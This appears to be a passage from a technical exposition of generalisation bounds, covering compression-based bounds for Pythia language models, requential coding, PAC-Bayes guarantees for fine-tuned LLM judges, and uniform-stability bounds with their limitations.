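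Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at four bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved as the models grew because the losses varied less and rounding did less harm. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), did not shrink, because C stays constant when the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed.

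The number of parameters may greatly overstate how much a model has learned. Prequential coding describes a model by transmitting its training text. The sender and receiver start with identical models, and the sender encodes each batch of text using the current model's predictions. Both then train on that batch, so the receiver ends up with the same trained model. Finzi and colleagues take the total number of bits sent, subtract the number needed to encode the text with the final model, and treat the difference as the information in the model. For Pythia, this difference grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, and it would fall below the size of the four-bit description at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

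In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out that this subtraction gives only an estimate, because no decoder can rebuild the model from the shorter description. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) rigorously connects a similar difference to a generalisation guarantee. It shows that the expected difference bounds the description length of the trained parameters under the distribution that the training algorithm induces.

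Qiu and colleagues instead construct a code that a decoder can use. A student model generates candidate training batches from a shared random seed. A teacher model, which can learn from real text, selects one of them, and the student trains on it. The code records only the selected batch's number. Recording that number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, so it adds almost nothing to the code's length when the two distributions are close. The decoder can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

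For models with the usual ratio of text to parameters, the description takes about one bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula with V = 50,000, going from four bits per parameter to one reduces C ln V + √(2C) from 2.0 to 0.64 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters. Their bounds are better than those four-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not raise the loss, and they improve as models grow. The guarantee covers the student, whose loss is slightly higher than the teacher's. Sending a real model this way can be too slow to be practical, so Qiu and colleagues compute an upper bound on the expected length of the code and show that the actual length stays close to it.

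Fine-tuning allows a much shorter description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies language models that evaluate text. The base model stays frozen, and training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adaptor. Because the base model does not depend on the sample, the description needs to include only the compressed adaptor. For a 1,000-bit adaptor trained on 10,000 examples, the simpler formula above gives a margin of 0.19 for 0–1 loss at δ = 0.05.

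### Stable algorithms

McDiarmid's inequality can also bound the trained model's gap without a supremum. Let A_S be the model that training returns on S. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example in S changes the loss of A_S by at most β on every possible example.

Consider the gap R(A_S) − R̂_S(A_S). Replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most β. In the training loss, the term for the replaced example changes by at most B/n, and each of the others changes by at most β/n. The gap therefore has bounded differences of at most 2β + B/n. Its average is at most β, because exchanging a training example with a new one turns the average gap into an average change in loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

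R(A_S) ≤ R̂_S(A_S) + β + (2nβ + B)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bousquet and Elisseeff published this argument in 2002. For n = 10,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.037 if β = 1/n and 2.5 if β = 1/√n. In the second case, the margin stays above 2 however large n is, because the 2β terms in McDiarmid's inequality combine to give a deviation of order β√n, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

Since the average gap is at most β, the factor √n looked avoidable. Feldman and Vondrák reduced it to logarithms in 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy left only a single factor of ln n in 2020. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most

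e·(33β ln(e²/δ) + B√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)).

Their proof splits the gap into a part that comes from each example alone and a part that comes from interactions between examples. It bounds the first part using bounded differences. For the second, it reduces the problem to random signs and bounds an exponential average by counting the fixed points of a random map. The earlier proof split the sample at many scales, which produced the factor ln n. Up to constants, no bound for uniformly stable algorithms can improve on β + B/√n at a fixed confidence level.

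The new bound has large constants. With 10,000 examples and β = 1/n, it gives a margin of 0.13, compared with 0.037 from McDiarmid's inequality. With β = 1/√n, it becomes smaller than the McDiarmid bound at about 35,000 examples and falls below 1 at about 209,000.

Uniform stability does not explain why ordinary networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues observe that it depends only on the algorithm, not on the labels. The small Inception network's gap on random labels is about 0.90. Since β cannot be smaller than the average gap, it must be about that large for random labels, and therefore for true labels too.

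Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is not uniformly stable either. It misclassifies the reversed version of a training example, with a margin of −28. If we replace that training example with another, the margin on the reversed version rises to about 4 and the answer becomes correct, which changes the loss by 1, so β = 1. The same replacement almost never changes the answer on a new example, and a weaker definition of stability that averages over the distribution would reflect this. Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest such definition is equivalent to bounding the generalisation error itself and has been hard to use effectively.
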